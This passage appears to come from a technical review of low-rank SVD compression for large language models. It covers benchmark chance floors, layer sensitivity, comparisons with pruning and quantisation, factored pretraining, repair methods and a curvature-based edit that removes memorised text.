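Some of SVD-LLM's perplexity figures look like the result of a technical fault. Its WikiText-2 perplexity on Llama-2-7B jumped from 10.67 at 70% kept to 570,818 at 60%, then fell to 182,643 at 50%, while its multiple-choice average declined smoothly over the same range. Xv, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ARA*, ran the same method on the same model and got almost identical perplexities at 80%, but only 16.14 at 60%.

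### Why multiple-choice scores hold up

Three of the seven multiple-choice tests used by Shao and colleagues have two options per question and the other four have four, so random guessing gives an average score of (3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25) / 7 = 0.357, the chance floor. ASVD's score of 0.353 on Llama-3.1-8B is below this floor, so it is no evidence that the model kept any ability.

Subtracting the chance score gives a more realistic picture. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.359 above chance, and SVD-LLM at 80% kept scored 0.159 above it. The compressed model thus retained 44% of the original's margin over chance, compared with 72% of its raw score. MoDeGPT retained 65% of the margin at the same level.

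The floor isn't exact either, because a model can give one answer more often than another. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, 62.2% of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answers "no" scores 0.378. SVD-LLM and Dobi-SVD both scored exactly 0.378 on Llama-3.1-8B at 60% kept. A model with chance scores on the other six tests would average 0.340 if it always answered "no" on BoolQ and 0.375 if it always answered "yes".

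Even a good compressed model can become biased towards answering "no". MoDeGPT's version of Llama-3.1-8B with 80% kept answered "yes" to 3.58% of the BoolQ questions and scored 0.412. When Shao and colleagues repeated the compression with three different samples of 128 calibration passages, the BoolQ score varied by 0.27, while the average of the other six tests varied by 0.003. A difference of a few points between two methods' overall averages may therefore come from BoolQ alone.

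Scores above the floor also overstate how well a model still predicts text, because a multiple-choice test only checks whether the right option ranks first. Suppose the original model assigns an average negative log probability per token of 1.0 to the right answer and 1.4 to the wrong one, and compression raises these values to 3.0 and 3.1. The perplexity of the right answer rises from 2.7 to 20, but the model still picks it.

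Accuracy follows perplexity more closely on some tests than on others. Across the compressed models Xu examined, the correlation between the two was 0.77 on HellaSwag, where the model scores whole endings to a passage, and 0.75 on PIQA, which works similarly. The correlation was only 0.20 on BoolQ, where the model scores a single token, and 0.45 on WinoGrande, whose makers removed questions that could be answered from superficial word statistics.

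*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) poses the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form to pruned models, which have had parts of the network removed rather than SVD components. After aggressive pruning, the models often failed to produce an answer that they could still pick from a list. SVD-truncated models may well behave the same way, since their perplexity rises a lot before their multiple-choice scores fall to chance.

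### Predicting the damage from the weights

Xu tried to predict the loss in performance from the weights alone, because testing every compressed version of a model takes a lot of compute. Xu compressed the attention matrices, the MLP matrices or both in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 270 million to 27 billion, keeping between 10% and 90% of the parameters. Xu then fitted 42 hand-written formulas to the results, along with others found by an automated search.

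Xu judged each formula by its leave-one-out correlation. To calculate this, Xu fitted the formula to all the results except one, predicted the missing one, and repeated this for each result. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the actual results.

Under ASVD, the share kept multiplied by the average stable rank predicted lost accuracy slightly better for attention (correlation 0.890) than for MLP layers (0.839). Under plain SVD, the best formula's correlation was only 0.280 when Xu pooled the attention, MLP and combined runs. For perplexity, the best pooled correlation under any method was 0.093, close to no relationship, although SVD-LLM's MLP runs alone gave 0.736.

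The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each of the two ASVD figures is based on only 16 results, and Xu chose the best of dozens of formulas after seeing how they performed. Many results also come from the same model at different levels of compression, so when one result is left out of the fit, others from the same model usually remain in it. Xu doesn't give confidence intervals or compare the formula with a straight line based on the share kept.

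#### The sign of the effect

The formula also doesn't match its explanation. Xu defines the compression ratio as parameters after compression divided by parameters before, which is the share kept, but then discusses it as the severity of compression. If it did measure severity, the product would be large when a method removes a lot from matrices that are hard to compress, but as defined, the product gets larger when a method removes less.

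Suppose one model has an average stable rank of 20 and keeps 80% of its parameters, while another has an average stable rank of 40 and keeps 40%. Multiplying stable rank by the fraction of parameters kept gives 16 for both models. Yet the second has lost three times as large a share of its parameters, and according to Xu's theory its weights should be harder to compress.

A strong leave-one-out correlation doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative, because fitting the regression sets the sign to match the data before the predictions are compared with the results. Xu does not report the fitted coefficients. The coefficient is presumably negative, since keeping more parameters should reduce the loss of accuracy. But a negative coefficient would mean that, at the same share kept, models with a higher stable rank lost less accuracy, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.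 Multiplying stable rank by the share removed would fit the theory better.

The theory itself rests on a lower bound on truncation error:

squared error / squared size of the matrix ≥ 1 − k / stable rank

This holds because none of the k components kept can be larger than the first. It is informative only when k is smaller than the stable rank, because otherwise the right-hand side is zero or negative. Compression methods usually keep far more components than that.

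*Q-First* (2026) shows that truncating matrices with a low stable rank can still greatly reduce performance. In a model 1,024 dimensions wide, the query and key matrices had a stable rank of about 48. Truncating them to 48 components, where the bound allows an error of zero, increased the loss by 1.92 bits per byte of text. Keeping 512 components still increased it by 0.15 bits per byte, which raises per-token perplexity by about half if a token averages four bytes.

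### Why errors in gated MLPs are hard to predict

A gated MLP layer multiplies its gate and up outputs together, so the errors in the two interact. For one hidden unit, let g be the gate's output after the nonlinear step and u the up matrix's output, with errors a and b. The error in their product is:

(g + a)(u + b) − gu = gb + ua + ab

The effect of each error depends on the other matrix's output. An error of 0.1 in u changes the product gu by 1 if g is 10, but by only 0.001 if g is 0.01. The signs of the errors matter too. Suppose g = 2 and u = 3, so the correct product is 6, and the error in g is a = 0.2. If the error in u is b = 0.3, the product becomes 7.26, but if b = −0.3, it becomes 5.94. The error in the product is 21 times larger in the first case. Because g and u change with every token, the singular values of the two matrices can't determine the error in the product.

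In attention, the main path for information is simpler. The value matrix transforms each position's vector, attention takes a weighted average of the results, and the output matrix transforms that average. If the attention weights stay fixed, these steps are all linear, and the sizes of the matrices and their errors bound the combined error. Xu argues that this is why damage to attention was easier to predict. However, attention sets those weights by multiplying approximate queries by approximate keys, and Xu's bound leaves this step out.

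The evidence that predictability differs between attention and MLP layers is weak. With 16 results each, the gap between 0.890 for attention and 0.839 for MLP layers could easily be chance, and the order reversed under SVD-LLM, with 0.536 for attention and 0.756 for MLP layers. Xu presents the explanation for the difference as a hypothesis that no controlled experiment has tested.

Xu also compared the two kinds of layer using random matrices with the dimensions of Qwen3, and concluded that attention is more sensitive to compression. The measured errors point the other way:

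| Share kept | Relative error, attention | Relative error, MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.070 | 0.341 |
| 49% | 0.390 | 0.781 |
| 10% | 0.941 | 0.995 |

Xu bases this conclusion on error growing 13-fold for attention and threefold for the MLP. Attention's error grew by a larger factor because it started so low. Trained matrices may also behave differently from random ones.

### Which matrices and layers tolerate truncation

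Experiments on trained models also suggest that attention tolerates SVD truncation better than MLP layers do. *SPQ* (2026) compares models compressed to the same memory size and finds lower perplexity when only the attention matrices are factored than when the MLP matrices or all the matrices are. Pruning, however, worked better on MLP layers than on attention. MLP layers therefore contain dispensable parts, but these may correspond more closely to hidden units than to singular components.

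This goes against Kaushal and colleagues' argument for factoring MLP matrices first because of their shape. A favourable shape evidently doesn't guarantee that the discarded components are unimportant. But compressing attention provides only limited savings, because attention holds a third of the parameters in a Llama-2 7B block and halving it shrinks the block by only about 17%. Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, found this trade-off on Llama-2 7B and GPT-J 6B. Compressing attention alone preserved perplexity but saved almost nothing, while compressing the MLP layers saved more but caused sharp performance losses. They used a different tensor decomposition for each type of layer, so their comparison is only indirect evidence about the SVD.

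Within attention, the query and key matrices usually tolerate truncation better than the value matrices, as Ji and colleagues found in Llama-2 7B. In *Q-First*, cutting the value matrices to 48 components raised the loss by 4.62 bits per byte, well over twice the increase from cutting the query and key matrices together.

Sparing the fragile matrices can flatten the degradation curve considerably. ARA, the method of Xv and colleagues, learns a rank for each matrix and may leave a matrix whole. The other matrices then have to shrink more to meet the same overall target. For Llama-2 7B with 80% of parameters kept, the results were:

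| Allocation of ranks | Perplexity, C4 | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.26 | 54.8% |
| Same share for every matrix (SVD-LLM) | 20.13 | 42.4% |
| Learned ranks, every matrix factored | 15.76 | 44.9% |
| Learned ranks, some matrices left whole | 10.10 | 52.1% |

Most of the improvement came from leaving some matrices whole, so much of the damage from uniform compression at this level comes from truncating a limited set of matrices that need nearly all their components. Under heavier compression, fewer matrices can be left whole. At 60% kept, ARA's perplexity was 27.57 and its accuracy was 41.4% on tests where guessing gives about 31%.

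In Llama-2 7B, ARA mostly truncated the query and key matrices and often left the value, gate and down matrices whole. In Qwen3-8B, the value, up and down matrices mattered most. The down matrix was therefore the only MLP matrix that was important in both models.

Zagitov and colleagues found a possible reason in the first MLP layer of Llama-2 7B. Its down matrix contains a "super weight", a single entry whose removal can raise perplexity by several orders of magnitude. When they truncated the matrix with plain SVD, restoring that entry took at least 1,500 of the 4,096 components. Restoring all the entries they had identified as critical took nearly all the components.

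Keeping 60% of this matrix's parameters leaves about 1,790 components. Fairly heavy compression would therefore preserve the super weight, but would lose many of the other critical entries. A layer without a super weight gave similar results, so the leading components of the raw weights do not capture all the structure that matters in these matrices. Whitening might recover the critical entries with fewer components, since many of them lie in columns that handle unusually large activations.

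The effect of pruning a layer also depends on its depth. When Zagitov and colleagues pruned one layer at a time, the middle layers had relatively little effect on perplexity, while the earliest and latest had more. *CARE* (2026) also found large differences between layers when halving the rank of one attention layer at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Truncating some layers caused almost no loss of accuracy, while truncating others caused a great deal, and the singular values predicted poorly which layers these would be.

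*SVD-Attention* (2026) uses a model's activations to identify attention layers that should be safe to truncate. In question-answering models, truncating the layers it selected lowered F1, a score out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer, by at most 1.75 points. Truncating the same number of other layers lowered it by up to 50 points. The position of the selected layers varied between models. In Llama-2 7B they were layers 8 to 11 of 32, while in DPT-Large, a vision model that labels every pixel of an image, they were layers 16 to 19, towards the end of the network.

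## When is low-rank factorisation worth using to compress a model?

Low-rank factorisation without further training is worth using for modest compression of a model that has no smaller version. It usually reduces quality less than structured pruning when removing 10% to 30% of the parameters, but quantisation saves far more memory for a similar loss of quality. Factorisation looks more promising when training is possible, because models trained in factored form from the start lose much less quality than models truncated afterwards.

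### Structured pruning at equal memory

Structured pruning deletes whole parts of a model, such as hidden units, attention heads or layers, and leaves smaller matrices. Quantisation keeps every weight but stores each with fewer bits.

Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *LACE-SVD*, compared their factorisation method with three pruning methods on LLaMA-7B, which takes up 12.90 GB uncompressed and has a perplexity of 5.68 on WikiText-2. They compressed the model to four sizes:

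| Method | 10 GB | 9 GB | 8 GB | 7 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE-SVD | 7.60 | 8.85 | 11.27 | 18.81 |
| SliceGPT | 8.78 | 12.73 | 16.39 | 27.41 |
| BlockPruner | 9.40 | 12.76 | 19.78 | 43.05 |
| LLM-Pruner | 9.88 | 12.21 | 18.94 | 21.68 |

Factorisation gave the lowest perplexity at every size, though its lead over the best pruning method fell from 31% at 8 GB to 13% at 7 GB. The comparison may overstate this advantage, because Liu, Hao and colleagues calibrated their method on WikiText-2, the same dataset used for this test. Removing 40% of the parameters multiplied their model's perplexity by 2.1 on WikiText-2 but by 2.9 on C4.

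Pruning did better at strong compression in a second comparison. Solgi, Madinei and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM*, tested their factorisation method, PGSVD, on two Llama-2 models. The WikiText-2 perplexities were:

| Model | Method | 90% kept | 70% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B (original 5.11) | PGSVD | 6.52 | 9.20 | 27.46 |
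| | SliceGPT | 6.69 | 11.94 | 25.84 |
| | LLM-Pruner | 7.11 | 13.56 | 31.05 |
| | ShortGPT | 6.98 | 33.21 | 268.11 |
| Llama-2 13B (original 4.57) | PGSVD | 5.36 | 7.09 | 18.04 |
| | SliceGPT | 5.88 | 9.97 | 10.77 |
| | LLM-Pruner | 5.57 | 12.19 | 32.20 |
| | ShortGPT | 5.40 | 30.48 | 187.23 |

SliceGPT had the lowest perplexity on both models when half the parameters were kept. Its large lead on the 13B model needs checking, because its perplexity there hardly rose when the share of parameters kept fell from 70% to 50%, while on the 7B model it more than doubled.

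Factorisation may fall behind because it has to remove more of a matrix's rank to save the same number of parameters. To halve the parameters of a square matrix, factorisation has to delete three-quarters of its components. Deleting half of the matrix's rows saves just as much and leaves a matrix with up to half the original rank. SliceGPT, the pruning method that beat factorisation, also rotates the residual stream to order its directions from most to least variable, then deletes the last ones. It therefore relies on leading components too, but takes them from the activations.

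The methods ranked differently on accuracy than on perplexity. With 80% of Llama-2 7B kept, LLM-Pruner averaged 62.28% on five reasoning tests, PGSVD 60.81% and SliceGPT 47.97%, compared with 68.55% for the original model. LLM-Pruner scored higher than PGSVD on three of the five tests. Unlike PGSVD, it uses gradients to decide what to remove.

PGSVD divides the rank budget by a simple rule that allows every matrix the same relative error in its weights, so matrices with more concentrated singular values lose more components. It then adjusts the two factors in turn to bring the matrix's outputs closer to the originals. With 60% of Llama-2 7B's parameters kept, this gave a perplexity of 13.46, against 15.03 when every matrix kept the same share of its parameters. A genetic search over rank allocations took 15 GPU-hours and lowered perplexity only to 13.18. Better rank allocation alone therefore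 seems unlikely to make factorisation worth using at this level of compression.

The results of Solgi and colleagues also allow a comparison between factorisation and the simpler option of using a smaller model from the same family. Llama-2 13B with 90% of its parameters kept had a perplexity of 5.36, worse than the 5.11 of the original Llama-2 7B, which has far fewer parameters. With 80% kept, the 13B model averaged 60.38% on a second set of five tests, while the original 7B model averaged 64.94%. Anyone who could choose between these models would do better to use the original 7B.

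### Memory and speed

Liu, Hao and colleagues measured LLaMA-7B's memory use and speed on a single Nvidia H200 GPU. Their results show what each gain costs in quality:

| Share kept | Memory | Speed | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 | Average accuracy, seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.90 GB | 1.00× | 5.68 | 7.34 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 10.55 GB | 1.26× | 7.39 | 10.99 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 8.15 GB | 1.51× | 12.00 | 21.30 | 0.40 |
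| 40% | 5.60 GB | 1.97× | 32.57 | 72.15 | 0.33 |

If running time were proportional to the number of parameters, keeping 80%, 60% and 40% of them would give speed-ups of 1.25×, 1.67× and 2.5×. The measured speed-up matches this at 80% but falls further short as more parameters are removed. The model that runs almost twice as fast is close to useless, because its score is near the 0.31 or so that guessing would get on these tests.

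The speedup from factorisation depends heavily on how many tokens the GPU processes at once. In *Building on Efficient Foundations*, Wei, Moalla and colleagues (2024) timed factored MLP layers on batches of 30,000 tokens. Layers with 63% of a full layer's parameters ran 1.4 times as fast as the full layer, and layers with 32% ran 2.5 times as fast. When a model generates text for a single user, it handles one token at a time and leaves much of the GPU idle. The extra multiplication in a factored layer then adds a delay, which can make it slower than a full layer.

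Wei and colleagues avoid the slowdown on small batches by multiplying the factors back into a full matrix and using that instead. This restores the original speed, but it requires storing the full matrix as well as the factors, so the factorisation no longer saves memory.

Factorisation does have a practical advantage over unstructured pruning, because the two thinner matrices it produces take up less memory on any machine. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, and Solgi and colleagues point out that standard hardware doesn't turn these scattered zeros into a proportional memory saving.

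### Combining factorisation with quantisation

Engineers often combine factorisation with quantisation because factorisation reduces the number of parameters and quantisation reduces the bits per parameter. The savings multiply, so a model with 80% of its original parameters, stored at 8 bits each instead of 16, takes up 40% of the original memory.

Quantisation can also compress a model only so far before another method is needed. In *SPQ*, simple rounding kept Llama-2 7B's perplexity stable at 8 and 6 bits per weight, but the model collapsed at 4 bits. Going from 8 bits to 6 saves a quarter of the memory, whereas factorisation alone broke down in the same experiments after saving about 15%, so it made sense to quantise first.

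*SPQ* factors the attention matrices, prunes hidden units from the MLP layers and stores everything at 8 bits. It divides the methods this way because attention tolerated SVD better in the experiments, while MLP layers tolerated pruning better. Pruning alone could save about 40% before perplexity rose sharply. However, *SPQ* applies plain SVD to the raw weights, keeping enough components to retain a chosen share of each matrix's squared Frobenius norm, and whitening might have made the MLP layers easier to factor.

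Quantisation provided almost all of the saving. Llama-2 7B takes 26.95 GB at 32 bits per weight and 7.21 GB at 8 bits. Adding SVD reduced the average size to 7.10 GB, and the smallest version with all three methods took 6.86 GB. The reported 75% reduction is measured from the 32-bit model, and would be about half if measured from a 16-bit version, the usual format for running models. UniComp, a comparison of compression methods, found that quantisation preserved performance best.

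Adding SVD to quantisation raised average perplexity from 4.72 to 4.76, and adding pruning raised it to 4.82. These small increases are probably real, because one-sided tests for an increase would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.02. *SPQ* treats them as statistically insignificant based on one-sided tests for a decrease, which gave p-values of 0.954 and 0.980.

The case for the combination is stronger when speed matters. In the *SPQ* experiments, quantisation made the model slower than it was at full precision, while factoring attention and pruning MLP layers reduced computation. The combined model generated text 1.3 times as fast as a model compressed to 8 bits with GPTQ, a standard quantisation method, and up to 1.9 times as fast as a 4-bit GPTQ model.

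Low-rank components can also make quantisation more accurate. An 8-bit format with evenly spaced levels has to cover the largest weight, so a single extreme value makes the spacing coarser for all the others. If the largest weight is 1.27, the levels can be 0.01 apart, but a weight of 12.7 would widen the gaps to 0.1. SVDQuant, a method for image-generating models, puts such outliers into a small low-rank part made of the leading components and stores the rest at 4 bits. This keeps the trailing components at lower precision instead of discarding them.

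### Low rank or late truncation?

Compression could damage a model for two reasons. A low-rank matrix might be unable to do what the layer requires, or a suitable one might exist but be hard to find by truncating a matrix trained at full rank. Comparing a truncated matrix with one trained at the same rank can distinguish these explanations.

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, using a lens for GPT-2 Small. A lens is a trained map that turns a model's internal activations into predictions of the next token, so it is a readout tool rather than an MLP layer. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's own, where a lower value means closer agreement.

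The learned part of the full-rank lens was far from low rank. Its best rank-64 approximation retained only 59% of its squared size. Truncating the lens to rank 64 raised the divergence at the final layer by 54%, but a new lens trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the full-rank result. Full-rank lenses trained from different random starting points varied by more than this 7%.

Pettyjohn and colleagues explain that two matrices can differ greatly in their entries and still give nearly the same predictions, because they only have to agree on the activations that occur, and only in ways that affect the final output. Whitening is based on the same reasoning, but in this experiment the components were ranked by their size in the weights before truncation. Some of the 54% may therefore come from choosing the wrong components, and a whitened truncation would be a fairer test.

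#### Training MLP layers in factored form

Wei and colleagues provide more direct evidence about MLP layers. They trained transformers with up to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, using a pair of low-rank factors in place of each MLP matrix and leaving attention at full rank. The largest models saw the same amount of text, with these results:

| MLP parameters | Total parameters | Training time | Perplexity |
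|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,274 million | 352 hours | 12.46 |
| 63% | 985 million | 302 hours | 12.86 |
| 32% | 744 million | 260 hours | 13.55 |

The smallest model has 58% of the full model's parameters, and its perplexity is only 9% higher. LACE-SVD nearly tripled LLaMA-7B's perplexity on C4 when it kept 60%. The models and texts differ, and LACE-SVD also compressed the attention matrices, but such a large gap suggests that late truncation causes much of the damage.

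The training runs were short by current standards, at about 20 tokens per parameter of the full model. Models trained for longer might use more of their rank. Wei and colleagues also trained models on 300 billion tokens, with factored MLP layers and fewer attention heads. These performed about as well as full-sized models on several multiple-choice tests, and sometimes better, particularly at the larger sizes.

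Factored layers are harder to train than ordinary ones. Wei and colleagues saw sudden jumps in the loss at high learning rates and slow progress at low ones. Their remedy, self-guided training, temporarily adds a full matrix W alongside the factors U and V:

output = α · Wx + (1 − α) · U(Vx)

The weight α falls from 1 to 0 during the first half of training, so the finished model contains only the factors. At 32% of MLP parameters, guided training cut the perplexity gap in the largest model to about 0.4. The rank was unchanged, so at least part of the original gap arose because the factors were hard to train, although the guided run also used more computation.

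Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, traced the instability to the size of the updates to the weight matrix W = ABᵀ. Multiplying A by 10 and dividing B by 10 leaves W unchanged, but it alters how much W changes when A or B is updated. For example, if A and B are single numbers, both equal to 1, adding 0.01 to B changes their product by 0.01. If A is 10 and B is 0.1, the same step changes the product by 0.1. In one attention matrix they tracked, the updates to W were 10 to 30 times as large as in ordinary training, measured by the largest singular value.

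Their method, Spectron, limits these updates. A step that changes A by ΔA and B by ΔB changes their product by:

ΔW = ΔA·Bᵀ + A·ΔBᵀ + ΔA·ΔBᵀ

Let a and b be the largest singular values of A and B, the factors of W. If the singular values of the changes ΔA and ΔB are at most ρ, and ρ is less than 1, then those of ΔW are at most ρ(a + b + 1). Spectron sets ρ to the learning rate divided by (a + b + 1), so the singular values of ΔW stay within the learning rate however the factors are scaled.

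Janson and colleagues factored every matrix except the embeddings, which convert tokens to and from vectors, at a quarter of full rank. Their 454-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 12.11 when trained with Spectron, 13.70 with self-guided training and 14.57 with AdamW, a standard training algorithm. The Spectron version also matched an ordinary 780-million-parameter model trained with the same amount of computation.

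That result doesn't quite show that low rank leaves performance intact, because the smaller model processed more text for the same computation, and an ordinary model with 454 million parameters would also improve with longer training. Janson and colleagues do find that factored models beat ordinary ones of similar size, but they trained each ordinary model only for the length considered optimal for its size. The factored models therefore had a larger training budget than the ordinary models they beat.

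Their projection for much larger models is also uncertain. They estimate that running costs would fall by up to 50% for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, nearly three million times as many as in their largest scaling experiment. The estimate assumes that the two scaling laws have identical constants, so the whole saving comes from a difference of 0.011 between the fitted exponents. In practice, their factored models still took longer to train than ordinary ones, because existing GPU software handles one large multiplication more efficiently than two small ones.

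*LaX* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that models trained in purely low-rank form often perform worse. In *CoLA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the design by putting a nonlinear step between the two factors, and produced models half the usual size. The nonlinear step prevents the factors from being multiplied back together, so the layers are no longer factorised matrices.

*SLTrain* (2024) keeps the factors linear but adds a sparse matrix, which has only a few nonzero entries. This used little extra memory and brought perplexity close to that of full-rank training, at slightly lower speed. The benefit is consistent with Zagitov and colleagues' finding that truncation loses a few critical entries in trained MLP matrices. A small set of individual weights may have effects that a limited number of shared directions can't easily reproduce, even when those directions are learned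 during training.

### Repairing a truncated model

Training a large model from scratch is rarely an option for someone who only wants to shrink it. The least compute-intensive way to repair a truncated model uses no gradient descent. LACE-SVD starts from whitened truncation and recalculates the output-side factor of each matrix by least squares. For the attention output and MLP down matrices, which write to the residual stream, it repeats the calculation with a target 70% of the way from the compressed output to the original output. It keeps the second correction only if the whole layer's output moves closer to the original.

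Liu, Hao and colleagues tested the parts separately on LLaMA-7B with 40% of its parameters kept:

| Method | Perplexity, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|
| Whitened truncation | 53.74 |
| With ranks chosen by each layer's effect on the loss | 45.18 |
| With least-squares update | 43.56 |
| With least-squares update and second correction | 38.25 |
| All three | 32.57 |

The second correction was sensitive to how far it moved the target. Moving it 80% of the way instead of 70% raised the final perplexity from 32.57 to more than 38, while moving it all the way gave about 33.6. Liu, Hao and colleagues chose 70% after comparing results on WikiText-2, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other text. Even with all the repairs, the C4 perplexity was almost ten times the original.

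A more involved option is to fine-tune the compressed model briefly, often with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the compressed weights and trains a small low-rank addition to each matrix. *SPQ* uses 200 steps of LoRA. Its final Llama-2 7B had a lower WikiText-2 perplexity than the original model (4.91 against 5.47) but a higher C4 perplexity (7.11 against 6.85). The WikiText-2 improvement probably came from fine-tuning, which adapted the model to Wikipedia-like text, rather than from compression. That makes the WikiText-2 score a poor measure of how much compression harmed the model.

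Short fine-tuning hasn't recovered the performance lost to very aggressive truncation. Kohlberger (2026), in *Spectral Compact Training*, cut the MLP matrices of SmolLM2-1.7B to between 32 and 256 components and trained the model for 2,000 steps on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. The truncated models ended with losses between 4.18 and 4.47 (perplexities of 66 to 87), compared with 1.29 (a perplexity of 3.6) for the full model.

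Kohlberger attributes the gap to the learning rate, which was 25 times higher for the truncated models and also applied to their full-rank attention layers. His evidence is that the final loss hardly depended on rank, and that 128 components did better than 256. But the loss could also have been similar at every rank because all the truncations were too severe for 2,000 steps to repair. Even the mildest kept only about 17% of the MLP parameters. Kohlberger acknowledges that the experiment doesn't identify the cause. Training the full model at the higher learning rate, or the truncated ones at the lower rate, would help identify it.

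He did use equal learning rates in a smaller experiment on SmolLM2-135M, keeping components that held 95% of the measured size of each matrix. After 400 steps the truncated model's perplexity was 1.8, compared with 1.3 for the full model. The gap was much smaller, but he also truncated much less, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations either.

Longer training can recover nearly all the performance lost to truncation on some tasks. In *Multi-Aspect Knowledge Distillation for Language Model with Low-rank Factorization*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) truncated the matrices of BERT-base, reducing it from 109 million parameters to 67 million. They then used distillation, training this smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Because the student had the same number of layers and width as the teacher, they could match the two models' internal activations directly.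 They matched the outputs of individual attention and MLP matrices in the lower layers, and attention patterns and whole-layer outputs in the upper layers.

The student averaged 82.0 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 82.1 for the teacher. Three other distilled models of the same size scored between 80.1 and 81.4. The training took 400,000 steps of 512 examples each, or about 205 million examples, so it was closer to a second round of pre-training than to a short recovery run. Liu, Mao and colleagues tested removing each part of the distillation loss, but they did not test starting the factors from random values. It is therefore unclear whether the leading components gave the student a useful start or the long training made the starting point largely irrelevant.

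## Which abilities and trained behaviours are lost first?

When researchers delete the parts of MLP matrices that few inputs rely on, a language model first loses the ability to recite its training text word for word. Arithmetic and memory for facts weaken next, while logical reasoning without numbers barely declines. This order comes from an edit that ranks parts of the weights by curvature instead of singular value. The evidence for SVD truncation itself is weaker, partly because many truncated models score close to chance on every test. Scores for privacy, ethics and fairness also shift after truncation, but for some of those shifts, a general loss of ability may be as good an explanation as damage to a trained safeguard.

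### Ranking pieces of a matrix by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of MLP weights that let a model recite passages from its training data. They ranked these parts by the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly prediction error rises as weights move away from their trained values. Near a minimum, moving a weight by d raises the loss by about ½hd², where h is the curvature. For example, a step of 0.1 adds about 0.5 to the loss if h is 100 and about 0.005 if h is 1.

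An exact calculation needs a number for every pair of weights, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ numbers for a matrix of 11,008 by 4,096. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which needs only two much smaller matrices:

A = average of aaᵀ, where a is the vector entering W

G = average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to W's output

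A measures how active each input direction is, and G measures how sensitive the loss is to each output direction. Apart from the averaging, A is the same second-moment matrix that whitening uses. Merullo and colleagues estimated both from about 20 million tokens of the kind of text used to train the model, and didn't need to label any of it as memorised.

The eigenvectors of A give a set of perpendicular input directions v, with eigenvalues μ, and those of G give output directions u, with eigenvalues λ. Every output direction combined with every input direction makes a rank-one piece, and W is the sum of all of them:

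W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

K-FAC estimates the curvature along each piece as λᵢμⱼ. The SVD pairs each input direction with a single output direction, so it splits an 11,008 by 4,096 matrix into 4,096 components, while the curvature method splits it into about 45 million pieces.

The link to whitening shows up in the estimated rise in loss when W changes by ΔW:

½ trace(G ΔW A ΔWᵀ)

If G were the identity matrix, this would be half the output error that whitening minimises. G adds information about which output errors matter for the model's predictions.

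Merullo and colleagues ranked the pieces by λᵢμⱼ alone and ignored the coefficients Cᵢⱼ. By the same approximation, deleting a piece raises the loss by ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². Deleting a piece with curvature 1 and coefficient 10 would therefore raise the loss by 50, while deleting one with curvature 10 and coefficient 1 would raise it by 5, even though the second piece ranks higher. The ranking reflects how much typical text depends on each piece's directions, so the lowest-ranked pieces are not always the least harmful to delete.

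#### Why memorised text has low average curvature

When curvature is averaged over many texts, memorisation appears in the low-curvature pieces, although earlier researchers had found that the loss curves sharply around individual memorised examples.

Suppose a model processes 10,000 passages. A direction that helps with all of them and has a curvature of 1 on each has an average curvature of 1. A direction that the model uses only to recite one passage might have a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.01. The second direction ranks far below the first by average curvature, even though it is critical for one passage.

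Before deleting anything, Merullo and colleagues checked this pattern by measuring how strongly memorised and ordinary text activated different input directions. At layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, a model with openly available training data, the bottom half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to ordinary text, while the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

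The singular components separated the two kinds of text less consistently. In the last layer, the leading tenth of components responded 26% more strongly to memorised text, the opposite of what one would expect if leading components held general structure and trailing ones held memorised details.

### Removing recitation

Merullo and colleagues edited the gate and up matrices in layers 23 to 25 of the 32 in OLMo-2 7B. In each matrix, they kept the highest-ranked components that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

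This leaves the matrices at full rank. For example, suppose a 2 by 2 matrix has four pieces with curvatures 100, 10, 10 and 1, and the target is to keep 95% of the total. The first three make up 120 of the 121, so the edit removes only the fourth. If the pieces' coefficients were 5, 2, 3 and 1, the edited coefficient matrix has rows (5, 2) and (3, 0), and its rank is still 2. The edit therefore doesn't shrink the model, and its effects may differ from those of rank truncation.

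To measure recitation, Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 passages from the training data that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens. They used half to tune the methods and half to test them. They also tested on 512 historical quotations they had not used for tuning. They compared their edit with Balanced Subnet, which switches off individual weights after training on examples of the text to forget, and with plain SVD truncation of the MLP matrices in layer 21. The truncation used pruning ratios of 50% for the gate matrix and 0.5% for the up and down matrices.

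| Method | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Quotations recited at least 75% correctly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 19.04 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.84 |
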